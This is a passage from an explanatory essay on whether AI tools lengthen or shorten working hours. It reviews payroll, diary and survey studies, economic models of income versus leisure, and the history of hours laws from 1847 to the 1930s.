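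Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to the monthly records that Danish employers file on pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, up to December 2024. The two groups had been on similar paths before the release, and chatbots had no detectable effect on recorded hours or earnings afterwards. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent, about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. That held even for people who used a chatbot every day.

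In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated the average time saved at 3 per cent. If users had taken all of that as time off, the drop in hours would have been visible in the records.

Some of the saved time went on work that chatbots had created. About 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers promoted them, compared with about 8 per cent where employers did not. Around a third of these new tasks involved checking the quality of what a chatbot had written or whether it followed the rules. Even among teachers who had not used a chatbot, one in ten reported new work because of AI, mostly in dealing with pupils who had used one.

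Danish payroll records are much more reliable than people's memories, but they show only the hours that employers write down. A salaried accountant who tries out prompts at home at night adds no recorded hours. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. An hourly contract can set a minimum time for each task, but it can't stop people from spending unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. Two jobs with identical payrolls may therefore involve different amounts of work. Gans adds that an employer might automate a task partly because workers like it and linger over it, which should worry anyone who expects machines to take the dull work and leave the interesting parts.

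### Denser days

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, observed this kind of voluntary work while she and Aruna Ranganathan, a Berkeley professor, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. Ye sat in on meetings, watched people at their desks, and interviewed more than 40 of them. She described the results to Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school.

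Employees took on tasks that had been their colleagues' or that nobody would have tried before. They sent prompts over lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so pauses in the day disappeared. They also ran several jobs at once, with AI working in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Nobody had told them to do this, and many found it exciting, but looking back over a longer period, some felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye thinks managers gradually come to expect the extra effort, which pushes people to do still more.

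This resembles the insurance clerks' raised target, except that the clerks raise it themselves. The study is better at explaining how saved time disappears than at showing how often this happens. It covers one company in the industry most enthusiastic about AI, has no comparison group, and doesn't count hours.

*AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), by the monitoring software company ActivTrak, draws on 443 million hours of computer activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. The average workday shrank by about 2 per cent, but according to ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace Report* (2026), productive hours rose by 5 per cent. ActivTrak also reports that some work moved to the weekend, with productive hours on Saturdays up by 46 per cent, and that healthy work patterns were at a three-year high.

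Fortune (2026) gave a much gloomier account of the same data. It reported that time on email rose by 104 per cent, time on chat and messaging rose by 145 per cent, and the average stretch of uninterrupted concentration got 9 per cent shorter. AI did not save its users time on any type of activity.

ActivTrak's next analysis covered about 9,100 employees at more than 450 companies from April to September 2026. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that heavy AI users were active for 8.4 to 9.1 hours a day, 48 to 90 minutes longer than non-users, who were active for 7.6 hours. An earlier ActivTrak report, summarised in HRTech Cube's *Workers Boost Productivity with Shorter, Efficient Days*, found a gap of eight minutes.

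The larger gap is between the heaviest users and people who use no AI, and those groups probably differ in other ways. Ambitious people and those with demanding jobs may work long days and also use every tool available. A fair test would follow the same people before and after they started using AI and compare them with similar people who never used it, as Humlum and Vestergaard did. ActivTrak also has a commercial interest in persuading employers that they need to monitor how their staff use AI.

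### Why the studies disagree

| Study | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 124,385 Americans, 2004 to 2023 | Diaries of one day, compared by how exposed the job is to AI | 2.25 more hours a week in more exposed jobs, or 1.15 after removing fixed differences between occupations |
| Suh and Oh | 5,512 Koreans, 2025 | Users' own estimates of active working time | 3.8 per cent less |
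| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danes, up to 2024 | Hours in payroll records, users against non-users | No effect, with changes above 2 per cent ruled out |
| Wilkins, on ActivTrak's data | 9,100 employees, 2026 | Computer activity, heavy users against non-users | 48 to 90 more minutes a day |

Most of these results could be true at once. A clerk might finish her usual tasks 3.8 per cent faster, spend the saved time on other tasks, and answer a few messages after dinner. If interviewed for the Korean survey, she would say that AI had saved her time. Her payroll record would show the same hours as before, and her diary would show a slightly longer day because of the messages.

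The sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile. If using AI lengthened the working week by several hours, some of the increase should appear in the Danish records, at least for people whose employers log overtime. Denmark may differ from the United States, where fewer workers have a union to limit their hours. None of these studies assigned AI tools at random, so each relies on the groups it compares being alike in everything except AI. The Danish study comes closest to showing that they were, but its data end in December 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone came into wide use.

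### What managers and staff reported in 2026

In late November 2026 several outlets reported that AI was shortening the working day. According to Ingham's *AI has cut daily working time* (2026), 43 per cent of directors and senior managers in the United Kingdom said that AI had cut the time they worked each day, as did 40 per cent in the United States, 38 per cent in Australia and 29 per cent in France. The research company Nielsen interviewed 1,701 of these managers in seven countries for monday.com, which sells software for managing work. Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026) reports that the interviews took place in April at organisations with at least 500 staff and recorded managers' impressions of their hours.

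The same British managers also gave reasons to doubt that AI had simply freed up their time. About 44 per cent were spending more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output, and 55 per cent said that finding and testing good uses for AI took more effort than it saved. Speed of output had also become more important in staff appraisals, 83 per cent said, so managers who go home earlier may be judging their staff more on how fast they work.

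Ordinary workers mostly disagree that their days are shorter, according to Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2026). Another poll, for the time-tracking company Hubstaff, suggests a narrower gap between managers and workers. It covered 1,068 full-time American workers in computer-based jobs in October 2026. Asked what they did with the time AI saved them, 39 per cent said they finished work earlier and 26 per cent said they used it for additional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use*. The 39 per cent is close to the American managers' 40 per cent, but it may not describe all workers, since those who saved no time could not use it to finish early. Hubstaff did not weight the answers to match the workforce.

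*AI at Work* (2026), by BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, found that among regular AI users, 60 per cent of leaders and 42 per cent of white-collar staff who manage no one save at least a full workday a week. The US Census Bureau's figures, also reported by EconoTimes, are far lower. In March 2026, 15 per cent of workers who had used AI on the job in the previous week thought it had saved them more than four hours. The two surveys differ partly because BCG counted only regular users.

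Gallup, a polling company that does not sell AI tools, found smaller changes. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how much mental effort they use.

In the Hubstaff poll, 46 per cent of AI users said they were expected to handle more work since they started using it, and 5 per cent said they were expected to do less. Hubstaff's chief executive, Jared Brown, complained that AI gives time back to individual employees but most organisations "aren't capturing it as capacity". He thinks they could count that time when planning their staffing for 2027. If they do, people who now finish early will probably get more to do.

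## Why workers have taken most of the gain as income

Even when employers have passed on the gains from better machines, workers have taken most of them as pay, so leisure has grown far more slowly than output. Economists disagree about how much choice workers had. Many think workers wanted the money more than the time. Others say workers were competing to match each other's spending, and some argue that employers never offered shorter hours.

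### What a pay rise does to the hours people want

Suppose the baker can choose her own hours. At $20 an hour, she works 40 hours a week and earns $800. She stops at 40 because another $20 would not be worth another hour of kneading. Then her wage doubles to $40. Each hour now pays more, which encourages her to work longer (the substitution effect), but she already has $1,600 at 40 hours, so another dollar matters less to her, which encourages her to work less (the income effect). If doubling her spending exactly halves the value of another dollar, an hour's pay is worth the same to her as before, so she keeps working 40 hours and takes the whole gain as income.

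Her choice can be written as an equation. Call her hourly wage w and her weekly hours h, so that she spends w × h. Economists often assume that the value of another dollar is 1 divided by her spending to the power σ (sigma), which measures how quickly dollars lose value as she gets richer. They let the burden of another hour grow with the hours she already works, as k × h^(1/θ). Here k measures how much she dislikes work and θ (theta) how readily she changes her hours. She works until the two sides are equal:

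w / (w × h)^σ = k × h^(1/θ)

Solving for h gives a simple result:

h = constant × w^(−ν), where ν = (σ − 1) / (σ + 1/θ)

When σ is 1, ν (nu) is 0 and her hours stay the same however much she earns. When σ is above 1, the income effect is stronger and her hours fall as her pay rises. When σ is below 1, her hours rise with her pay. Fukui (2025) derives the same result, using different letters, in the lecture slides *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time*.

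Suppose σ is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, which makes ν about 0.19. When the baker's wage doubles, she cuts her week from 40 hours to about 35 and earns about $1,400. She could have earned $1,600 by keeping her old hours, or her old $800 by working 20. So she takes three quarters of the gain as income and a quarter as time off.

Keynes expected people to choose hours much closer to the 20. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman thinks Keynes underestimated how strongly pay induces even well-off people to work. In his chapter in Pecchi and Piga's collection, which Econlib quotes, Freeman describes the contest between the two effects as "more of a fair race" than Keynes had supposed.

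### A rule for falling hours

For decades most models of the whole economy assumed that the two effects cancel exactly, because paid hours per American adult have shown no clear trend since the Second World War. Two economists at Stockholm University, Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that post-war America is the exception. In 25 countries, paid hours per person fell by about 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. In the United States they fell by 0.29 per cent a year between 1900 and 2005. Boppart and Krusell put the typical fall at a little under 0.5 per cent a year and sum it up in a rule:

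hours(t+1) / hours(t) = γ^(−ν)

t is the year and γ (gamma) is the growth factor of productivity, so γ is 1.02 when productivity grows by 2 per cent a year. If hours fall by 0.4 per cent a year, the left side is 0.996 and ν must be about 0.2. If they fall by 0.5 per cent, ν is about 0.25. When ν is 0.2, spending grows by about 1.6 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent, so people take four fifths of each year's gain as income and one fifth as time off.

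Boppart and Krusell also showed mathematically that only one family of preferences fits this pattern, assuming that preferences never change while productivity, spending and hours all move at constant rates. In that family the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. The usual assumption of constant hours is the special case in which ν is 0.

The rule describes a long trend and explains little about particular decades. Hours fell more than three times as fast between 1913 and 1929 as in the decades before, and tastes or productivity growth can hardly have changed that much. The early figures in Boppart and Krusell's 25-country series, except Britain's, are also extrapolations, so some of the trend's steadiness comes from the method. Fukui adds that the behaviour of American lottery winners implies a weaker income effect than the rule requires.

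Boppart and Krusell suggest four reasons why hours per American adult stopped falling: tax cuts, the baby boom, women's move into paid work, and median wages that barely grew. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2017), their later paper with Jonna Olsson, puts forces of this kind into a model that uses the baker's values of σ and θ. The model reproduced the hours of American men and women since 1960 quite well, but they had to assume that a job was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008. Nobody has measured that burden, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

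### When the fifteen-hour week would arrive

If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and ν is 0.2, the rule implies that a 35-hour week gets about eight minutes shorter in the first year. It falls to about 29 hours after 50 years and about 23 and a half after a century, and it reaches Keynes's fifteen hours after a little over 200 years.

For the week to shrink from 35 hours to 15, a factor of 2.33, productivity must rise by a factor of 2.33^(1/ν), which is about 69 if ν is 0.2 and about 30 if ν is 0.25. At 2 per cent growth a year, that would take 214 or 171 years respectively, so the fifteen-hour week would arrive between about 2200 and 2240. By then people would be consuming 13 to 30 times as much as they do now. On this account, people do want shorter hours, but they take most of the gain from higher productivity as extra consumption.

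The result depends on how fast hours fall. *Endogenous Working Hours Overlapping Generations and Balanced Neoclassical Growth* (2023) cites an estimate that hours per worker fell by 0.57 per cent a year between 1870 and 2000. At that rate the wait would be about 150 years, but the estimate draws on Huberman and Minns's series, which probably exaggerates the fall.

We can apply the same rule to Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week. Suppose people worked 48 hours a week in 1930, eight hours a day for six days. If productivity then rose eightfold, his most optimistic figure, the rule predicts a week of 28 to 32 hours. To reach 15 hours, ν would have to be about 0.56, more than twice what Boppart and Krusell's figures imply.

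Some people expect AI to raise productivity much faster than 2 per cent a year. With faster growth, people would sooner reach the income at which they want a fifteen-hour week, but that income would be the same.

| Productivity growth a year | Cut in the 35-hour week in the first year (ν = 0.2) | Years to a 15-hour week (ν = 0.25) | Years to a 15-hour week (ν = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8 minutes | 171 | 214 |
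| 5 per cent | 20 minutes | 69 | 87 |
| 10 per cent | 40 minutes | 36 | 44 |
| 30 per cent | 1 hour 47 minutes | 13 | 16 |

At 10 per cent growth, someone starting a career now could reach the fifteen-hour week before retiring. At 30 per cent, a deliberately extreme case, a child born today would never work a longer week than that.

These dates depend on pay rising as fast as productivity, as it does in Boppart and Krusell's model. AI could break that link. If it does the baker's work more cheaply than she can and her pay halves, the rule predicts that she will want to work about 40 hours instead of 35. If productivity doubles but her pay stays the same, she keeps working 35. Boppart and Krusell make the same point about the United States since the late 1970s, where the rule predicts constant hours for workers whose pay has barely grown.

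If most of the gain instead goes to the people who own the machines, they become richer without earning more per hour. Only the income effect then applies to them, as it did to the English gentlemen whom Becker and Rayo think misled Keynes. The owners could stop working altogether, while people who live on wages gain no free time.

Working hours might also fall because fewer people have jobs. Krusell, Olsson and Boppart (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Future*, point out that jobs do not divide easily into small pieces, since few people would train for years or commute for an hour to work three hours a day. They therefore expect a growing share of people to stop working, while those who remain keep something like a normal week. In their projection to 2060, American mothers of young children leave paid work first. That would give some people more time away from paid work, but it is hard to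 write a novel while caring for young children.

Finally, the calculation extends the trend far beyond anything on record. American output per hour rose about ninefold in the twentieth century, and nobody has observed how people behave after a thirtyfold rise.

### Richer and poorer countries

If higher pay makes people want more free time, people in rich countries should work less than people in poor ones. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos tested this in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (2017), using household surveys from 80 countries and concentrating on 49 that measured hours in the same way. Adults, including those without jobs, worked an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries, 21.7 in the middle third and 19.0 in the richest. People in a country with twice the output per hour of another typically worked about 10 per cent less. Fukui notes that this fits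 well with the long-run trend.

However, about three quarters of the gap in working hours between rich and poor countries came from differences in how many people had jobs, and about a quarter from shorter hours per worker. Workers averaged 38.4 hours a week in the poorest countries, 41.1 in the middle group and 35.0 in the richest. The gap was widest among older people. Those over 55 averaged 21.8 hours of paid work a week in poor countries and 7.6 in rich ones, which suggests that pensions matter a great deal.

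Bick and colleagues then looked at the hourly pay of individual employees. Better-paid people worked shorter hours, and the pattern was almost as strong when they compared people only with others in the same country. Low pay therefore seems to explain long hours better than anything else about living in a poor country. Some of the pattern may come from measurement error, because researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing earnings by hours, so people who overstate their hours also appear to earn less per hour than they do. With a second measure of hours, the link weakened in Turkey, Mongolia and Uganda and reversed in Peru.

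In the richest countries, better-paid people work at least as long as everyone else. Bick and colleagues cite the economic historian Dora Costa, who found that the best-paid Americans worked the shortest days in the 1890s, but that this pattern had reversed by 1973 among women and by 1991 among men. It is odd that the best-paid Americans now work longest if rising pay has shortened the working week over the past century.

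Boppart and Krusell reply that some people may work especially long hours during the few years when their pay is unusually high. Others may mind work less than most, and so both study longer and work longer hours. Boppart and Krusell also cite a 2014 study of Americans which found that, after allowing for age, better-paid people worked slightly shorter hours, implying a ν of 0.184. They admit that they are "not entirely sure of what the data says".

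Bick and colleagues prefer a different model, in which everyone must first buy a minimum amount of goods, estimated at $892 a year. That is nearly half the spending of a family living on $2,000 a person, so a rise in pay makes the minimum much easier to cover, and people work less. For someone who spends $40,000, the minimum is only about 2 percent of spending, so the income and substitution effects almost cancel and hours change little.

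Both models fit the fall in hours so far, but they disagree about the future. Boppart and Krusell expect hours to keep falling as long as pay rises. In the subsistence model, hours level off before reaching fifteen a week, however productive people become. British hours have stopped falling, which fits the subsistence model, but Japanese hours are still falling, which fits Boppart and Krusell's. Taxes could also explain some of the gap between countries, since they are higher in rich ones and reduce the reward for work. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos built a model with both taxes and income effects and concluded that income effects matter more.

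### New things to buy and less time to enjoy them

The simplest explanation for such a weak income effect is that there is always something new to buy. By 2005 an average American worker could produce in under nine hours what took 48 hours in 1930. Jon Murphy, an Econlib reader, commented that anyone content to live like an English gentleman of the 1920s could probably manage on 15 hours of work a week, but would have to give up air conditioning and many electronic goods.

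New goods explain why people keep wanting more money, but not the timing of when they stopped seeking shorter hours. Cars, radios and refrigerators spread through American households in the 1920s, yet working hours fell by a fifth between 1913 and 1929. If new goods alone kept people at work, the working week should have stopped shrinking in the 1920s.

The Swedish economist Staffan Linder gave a less obvious explanation in *The Harried Leisure Class* (1970). As pay rises, he argued, an hour of free time costs more in lost earnings, so people try to get more out of each hour by combining it with things they buy. Suppose a violinist earns $20 an hour. Two hours of practice cost her $40 in lost pay, while a two-hour concert with a $60 ticket costs $100, or two and a half times as much. If her pay rises to $60 an hour, the practice costs $120 and the concert $180, only one and a half times as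 much. The concert has become cheaper relative to practice.

Linder's argument matters for anyone who hopes to make art, because learning an instrument takes a lot of time and few purchases. It also fits the experience of highly paid Americans. Harford (2015), in *The rewards for working hard are too big for Keynes's vision*, notes that the best-educated and highest-earning Americans began to lose free time in the mid-1980s, while Americans in general had more than in 1965.

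The rising cost of time is a weaker explanation of working hours. It is another name for the substitution effect, and hours fell for most of a century even as the cost of time multiplied. Only people who could be earning during their free time bear this cost. A salaried accountant with a fixed 40-hour week loses no pay by practising on a Tuesday evening.

### Keeping up with richer people

Keynes thought the desire to outdo others might have no limit, and several economists think that desire has used up much of the gain from growth. The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in 1899 that people copy the spending of those above them. They copy spending more than leisure because strangers can see a person's coat or carriage but can't see how much free time that person has.

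Bowles and Park modeled this in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (2005). In their model, a worker's satisfaction depends on her own spending minus a fraction, v, of what a richer group spends. Take a clerk who earns $20 an hour and would work 35 hours a week if she ignored everyone else. The people she looks up to spend $2,000 a week and v is 0.05, so their spending lowers her satisfaction as much as losing $100 of her own would. She works 40 hours to make up the $100. If the richer group doubles its spending and her wage stays the same, she works 45 hours. If her wage doubles too, she works 40 again, so in this model nobody gains free time when everyone's pay rises together.

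Bowles and Park tested the model on ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality by comparing earnings at the 90th percentile with median earnings. They allowed for wages, national income, unemployment, union membership, the share of women in work and fixed differences between countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in inequality went with 3.4 per cent more working hours, or about 60 hours in an 1,800-hour year. If their estimates are taken literally, the difference in inequality accounts for 59 per cent of the 1992 gap in hours between the United States and Sweden.

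Freeman and the economist Linda Bell explain the link differently. Where pay is very unequal, a promotion is worth more, so people work longer to win one. Bowles and Park reply that hours also rise with pay gaps between industries, and an insurance clerk cannot win a banker's salary by impressing her own manager. Park also found that American wives were more likely to be employed where men's earnings were more unequal, which has nothing to do with their husbands' promotions. These are good arguments that promotion is not the whole explanation, though Bowles and Park accept that both forces probably operate. Their case for cause and effect would be much stronger if they had found a source of change in inequality unrelated to hours.

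Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck (2022), in *Varieties of the rat race*, found a similar link in 18 countries from 1983 to 2019 using more comparable hours data, though they too do not claim to have proved a cause. They also cite a survey that asked Americans how much a family of four needs to get along. The answer was 68 per cent of the median income for such a family in 1950, fell to 53 per cent by 1980, and has passed 70 per cent in recent years. Hours per American worker fell while the amount people said they needed lagged behind incomes, then rose from 1980 until the early 2000s as that amount caught up.

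Some of that growing need may come from competition for things that only a few can have, which the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods in 1976. Harford's example is a house in a pleasant area with good schools. Suppose 20 families want the ten houses near the best school. If they all work five more hours a week to bid for one, prices rise and ten families still miss out. Cheaper manufacturing does not help, because it cannot add houses next to that school. The economist Robert Frank adds that extra spending at the top spreads downwards, as each group adjusts its spending to that of the group just above it. Consistent with this, Behringer and colleagues found longer hours among highly educated workers in countries where private markets provide more of education, though not among the less educated.

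Their data also pose a problem for the status explanation. In unequal countries, the people who work long weeks are mostly well paid, so they have fewer people above them to envy. In 1979, the worst-paid American men were more likely than the best paid to work 50 hours or more a week. By the 2000s, the best paid were the most likely to. Bigger rewards for promotion explain this at least as well as envy does.

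Status also does little to explain the long fall in hours since 1870. Bowles and Park acknowledge that Veblen expected spending to crowd out leisure and that the opposite happened. They suggest that one cause was the shrinking share of income going to the very rich for much of the twentieth century. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Doing the best you can* plots that share against hours in ten countries from 1900 to 2000, and a higher share generally goes with longer hours. But incomes, unions and laws also changed over the century, so the chart cannot show how much of the fall was due to less envy.

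### Whether workers were ever offered the time

All of these explanations assume that workers can choose their hours. In the recorded talk *Why do we work so hard*, the economist Juliet Schor argues instead that people choose a job and the hours come with it. If so, the pattern of the past century reflects what employers offer more than what workers want.

Employers have a reason to prefer long hours. Suppose health insurance, training and a desk cost a company $10,000 a year for each employee, however many hours they work. Eight people working 40 hours a week cost it $80,000 a year in these overheads. Ten people working 32 hours a week do the same work but cost $100,000. A four-day week at the same hourly wage would therefore cost the company $20,000 a year more, unless people worked faster.

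Schor describes the result as a cycle of work and spend. In her account, employers pass on the gain from better machines as pay, without asking workers whether they would prefer shorter hours. Workers spend the money and get used to the new standard of living, and the next gain arrives as pay again. A clerk whose pay rises by 3 per cent a year after inflation earns about a third more after ten years. If she had taken the same gains as time, her 40-hour week would have shrunk to about 30 hours on her old pay.

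Schor's best-known figure comes from *The Overworked American* (1993), which reported that Americans were working about a month more per year than two decades earlier. The sociologist John Robinson objected, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Work and Spend Cycle Makes Company Slaves*, that the survey behind her figures was unreliable. The diary studies support Robinson, since they found more leisure in 2003 than in 1965. Schor's argument about choice does not depend on the figure, because employers could refuse shorter weeks even if hours had stayed the same.

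Economists usually reply that competition gives workers a choice. If many people wanted a four-day week for four days' pay, a company that offered it could hire good staff cheaply, and others would copy it. Bowles and Park add that both employers and unions gain from giving workers the hours they like. They cite surveys in which most workers prefer their current hours and pay to working more for more pay or less for less pay. Most workers in the European Community preferred a pay rise to a cut in hours. The market does not suit everyone, however, since a significant minority in the rich countries wanted different hours.

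Boppart and Krusell reply more broadly that, over a century or more, laws and labour contracts must themselves respond to what people want, so employers' rules cannot be the deepest cause of the fall in hours. That is plausible for a fall that so many countries share, but less convincing for the gap between American and German hours, which has widened although both countries are rich.

The surveys cannot settle the argument, because Schor's account also predicts that workers will say they prefer income to time off. A clerk who has spent ten years of pay rises on a bigger mortgage will truthfully say that she would rather keep her salary than have Fridays off.

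## How shorter hours were won and why progress stalled

Historians disagree about why the working day got shorter. Some think that better machines raised wages, that better-paid workers chose to work less, and that laws and strikes mostly confirmed reductions the market had already brought about. Others think employers would have kept the whole gain from better machines if unions and voters had not forced them to share it. If wages were the cause, hours should have fallen wherever pay rose, even without a law, whereas if campaigns were the cause, hours should have fallen when and where a campaign succeeded, even if pay had not risen.

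### The first factories and the first hours laws

Machines at first made the working day longer. Mill owners wanted to run their looms for as many hours as possible, to spread the cost of each loom over more cloth. According to a history of the American working week by the economic historian Robert Whaples, textile workers in Lowell, Massachusetts, worked about 74 hours a week, and in the 1830s the mills added about fifteen minutes to the day, partly by lighting the rooms in winter.

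Britain was the first country to restrict factory hours effectively. An act of 1833 covered the youngest textile workers, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. Some owners got round it by employing them in relays, which kept the mill open and the men at work for longer. In 1850 Parliament largely ended this by fixing the times of day between which women and teenagers could work, though in return it let their week rise to 60 hours. The law did not cover men, but most men went home at the same time because a mill could not run without the women and teenagers. Since hours fell on a set date in one industry, rising wages are a poor explanation for the change.

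The first American laws were much weaker. New Hampshire in 1847 and Pennsylvania in 1848 declared ten hours the legal workday, but both allowed employers and workers to agree to longer hours. After the Civil War eight states passed eight-hour laws with the same exemption, and hours fell in only a few places. Massachusetts passed the first enforceable ten-hour law in 1874, and it covered only women.

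*How Long Was the Workday in 1880?* (Atack and Bateman, 1990) found that the average American factory day was already almost exactly ten hours in 1880. American men had therefore reached the ten-hour day with almost no help from the law, which supports the economists who stress wages. *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, a study of Europe, North America and Australia between 1870 and 1900, also supports them. It found shorter working weeks in richer countries, although it attributes some of the differences to national habits and hours laws.

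### The eight-hour day

American unions chose 1 May 1886 as the date from which workers would work no more than eight hours a day. The campaign's slogan included "eight hours for what we will", but the campaigners disagreed about pay. Some strikers insisted on keeping the daily wage they had earned for ten hours, a 25 per cent rise per hour, while others would have accepted eight hours' pay. Terence Powderly, who led the Knights of Labor, then the largest union, opposed the strike because he thought low incomes forced people to work long hours. After a bomb killed policemen at a rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago, public opinion turned against the movement. Whaples cites estimates that the strikes nevertheless shortened the week for about 200,000 workers, and that strikes led by the carpenters' union won the eight-hour day for nearly 100,000 more in 1890.

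The larger change came between 1914 and 1919, when the average week in American factories fell from about 55 hours to 51. Whaples compared 274 cities and 118 industries to find out why. He attributes about half of the fall to the wartime boom, which raised real wages by more than 18 per cent. The wartime drop in immigration explains about a fifth, because it left employers with fewer people willing to work very long hours, and the growth of unions explains about a seventh. Factory electrification and new government rules also contributed. State laws limiting hours had almost no separate effect on the differences between cities, possibly because legislators passed them only after hours had fallen.

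Most economic historians agree with him. In a survey that Whaples published in 1995, more than 80 per cent accepted that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason the factory week shortened before the Depression. About two thirds rejected the claim that unions were the main reason.

But wages alone probably explain much less than half of the wartime fall. Whaples also found that in cities where wages were 1 per cent higher, the working week was only 0.05 to 0.13 per cent shorter. At that rate, an 18 per cent rise would have cut a 55-hour week by little more than an hour at most, and the actual fall was over four hours. Much of the boom's effect must have come from the shortage of workers, which let people insist on shorter hours because employers could not easily replace them. Economists count this as a labour-market effect, but it is also bargaining power, and the government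 added to it. Congress gave railway workers the eight-hour day in 1916 to prevent a national strike, and the National War Labor Board awarded it in almost every dispute over hours that it heard.

Whaples also found that in 1919, cities with more horsepower and more capital per worker had longer working weeks, which counts against the idea that machines shorten the day directly. Blast furnaces ran day and night, and the men who worked them commonly did 84 hours a week. A steel strike that year failed to change this. US Steel moved from twelve-hour to eight-hour days only in 1923, after President Harding had pressed for the change and immigration restrictions had cut off its supply of men willing to work such hours.

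Wages explain even less of what happened in Europe. German workers won the eight-hour day in November 1918, just after Germany lost the war, when their real pay was well below its pre-war level. Revolution had broken out, and employers conceded the shorter day to the unions because they feared something worse. France and Spain passed eight-hour laws in 1919. That autumn the new International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first convention, which set an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week in industry. Britain never ratified it, but British unions negotiated shorter weeks for about six million workers that year.

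The eight-hour day reached both winners and losers of the First World War within about a year, so it can't have depended mainly on how fast pay was rising in each country. Higher productivity since 1870 had made it affordable, and unions took advantage of governments' and employers' fear to win it. When that fear passed, unions lost some of what they had won. In December 1923, the German government let employers go back to ten-hour days in many cases.

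### The five-day week, paid holidays and overtime

Some employers shortened hours without much pressure. Henry Ford gave his workers a five-day week in 1926, arguing that rested workers produced more and needed free time to use a car. Whaples counts 32 large establishments that had a five-day week by 1920, many of them in industries with mostly Jewish workers who wanted Saturdays off, although an extract in The Correspondent from a book by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman calls Ford the first to introduce it. Ford employed more than half of the roughly 400,000 Americans who had a five-day week. Of 32 prominent businessmen who gave their opinion of a shorter week in 1926, only two saw merit in it.

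Paid holidays came mainly through politics. In June 1936 almost two million French workers went on strike after the left won an election, and the new government gave employees two weeks of paid holiday and a 40-hour week. The ILO adopted a minimum of six paid days a year that same month, and a 1938 British law encouraged employers to give a week. The United States has never required employers to give paid holidays, and days off account for much of the gap between American and German working hours.

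American law has regulated working hours by the week. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a limit of 44 hours, falling to 42 after a year and 40 after two, according to the encyclopedia entry *Fair Labor Standards Act (1938)*. Employers could exceed the limit if they paid one and a half times the normal rate for the extra hours.

An employer can partly escape a rule like this by lowering the normal rate. Suppose a shop assistant earns 50 cents an hour for 44 hours, or $22 a week. Under a 40-hour limit, the same week costs the shop $23. If the shop cuts her rate to 47.8 cents, it again pays $22 for the same hours. But the act also created a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour. If she already earns that, the shop can't cut her rate, so it has a reason to send her home after 40 hours.

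The economic historian Dora Costa (2000) found in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* that, when the act first took effect, a 5 per cent cut in the standard week reduced the share of people in shops and wholesale businesses working more than 40 hours by at least 18 per cent. In the South, where pay was lower and the minimum wage affected more people, the share fell by 23 per cent among men and 43 per cent among women. In a working-paper version, Costa (1998) also reports that the shorter hours did not lead employers to hire more people.

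The law therefore shortened hours, most of all for low-paid workers with little bargaining power. It mattered less in factories, where the Depression had already pushed the average week below 40 hours. After the war the factory week settled near 40 hours, where overtime pay begins, and has stayed there.

### The thirty-hour bill

Five years before the act, the United States came close to a much shorter week. By 1932 about half of American employers had cut hours, many of them to share the remaining work. President Hoover's commission on work sharing estimated that such cuts had saved three to five million jobs. In April 1933, with about a quarter of the workforce unemployed, the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that would have set a thirty-hour week. Some observers expected it to become law within a month.

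President Roosevelt supported the idea at first and then backed away. He disliked a clause banning imports made by people who worked more than thirty hours, and business leaders persuaded him that the bill might be disastrous. He supported the National Industrial Recovery Act instead, under which each industry drew up its own code of pay and hours. The official in charge wanted a 35-hour week in every code, but that plan had collapsed by late August. About half of the workers covered got a 40-hour limit, and nearly 40 per cent got a longer one.

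The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt of the University of Iowa, who has written most about this episode, thinks labour leaders made an unspoken bargain, giving up the thirty-hour bill in return for the legal right to organise in the recovery act. He also sees the whole New Deal as a way to hold off the demand for shorter hours by creating work through public jobs and faster growth. Whaples notes that most historians explain the recovery act differently. He criticises Hunnicutt for relying heavily on what intellectuals wrote about shorter hours and paying too little attention to what workers and employers decided.

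Hunnicutt's account does fit the decades that followed. In 1950 the car workers' union signed a five-year contract with General Motors that included a pension, health insurance and a yearly rise meant to reflect higher productivity. The union thus took its share of the gain from better machines as money. Left-wing activists went on demanding "30 for 40", thirty hours' work for forty hours' pay, and a 1960s pamphlet in the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line presents shorter hours as a cause that had united workers across borders. Whaples says that union leaders who announced a new push for shorter hours usually found that most of their members did not want one.

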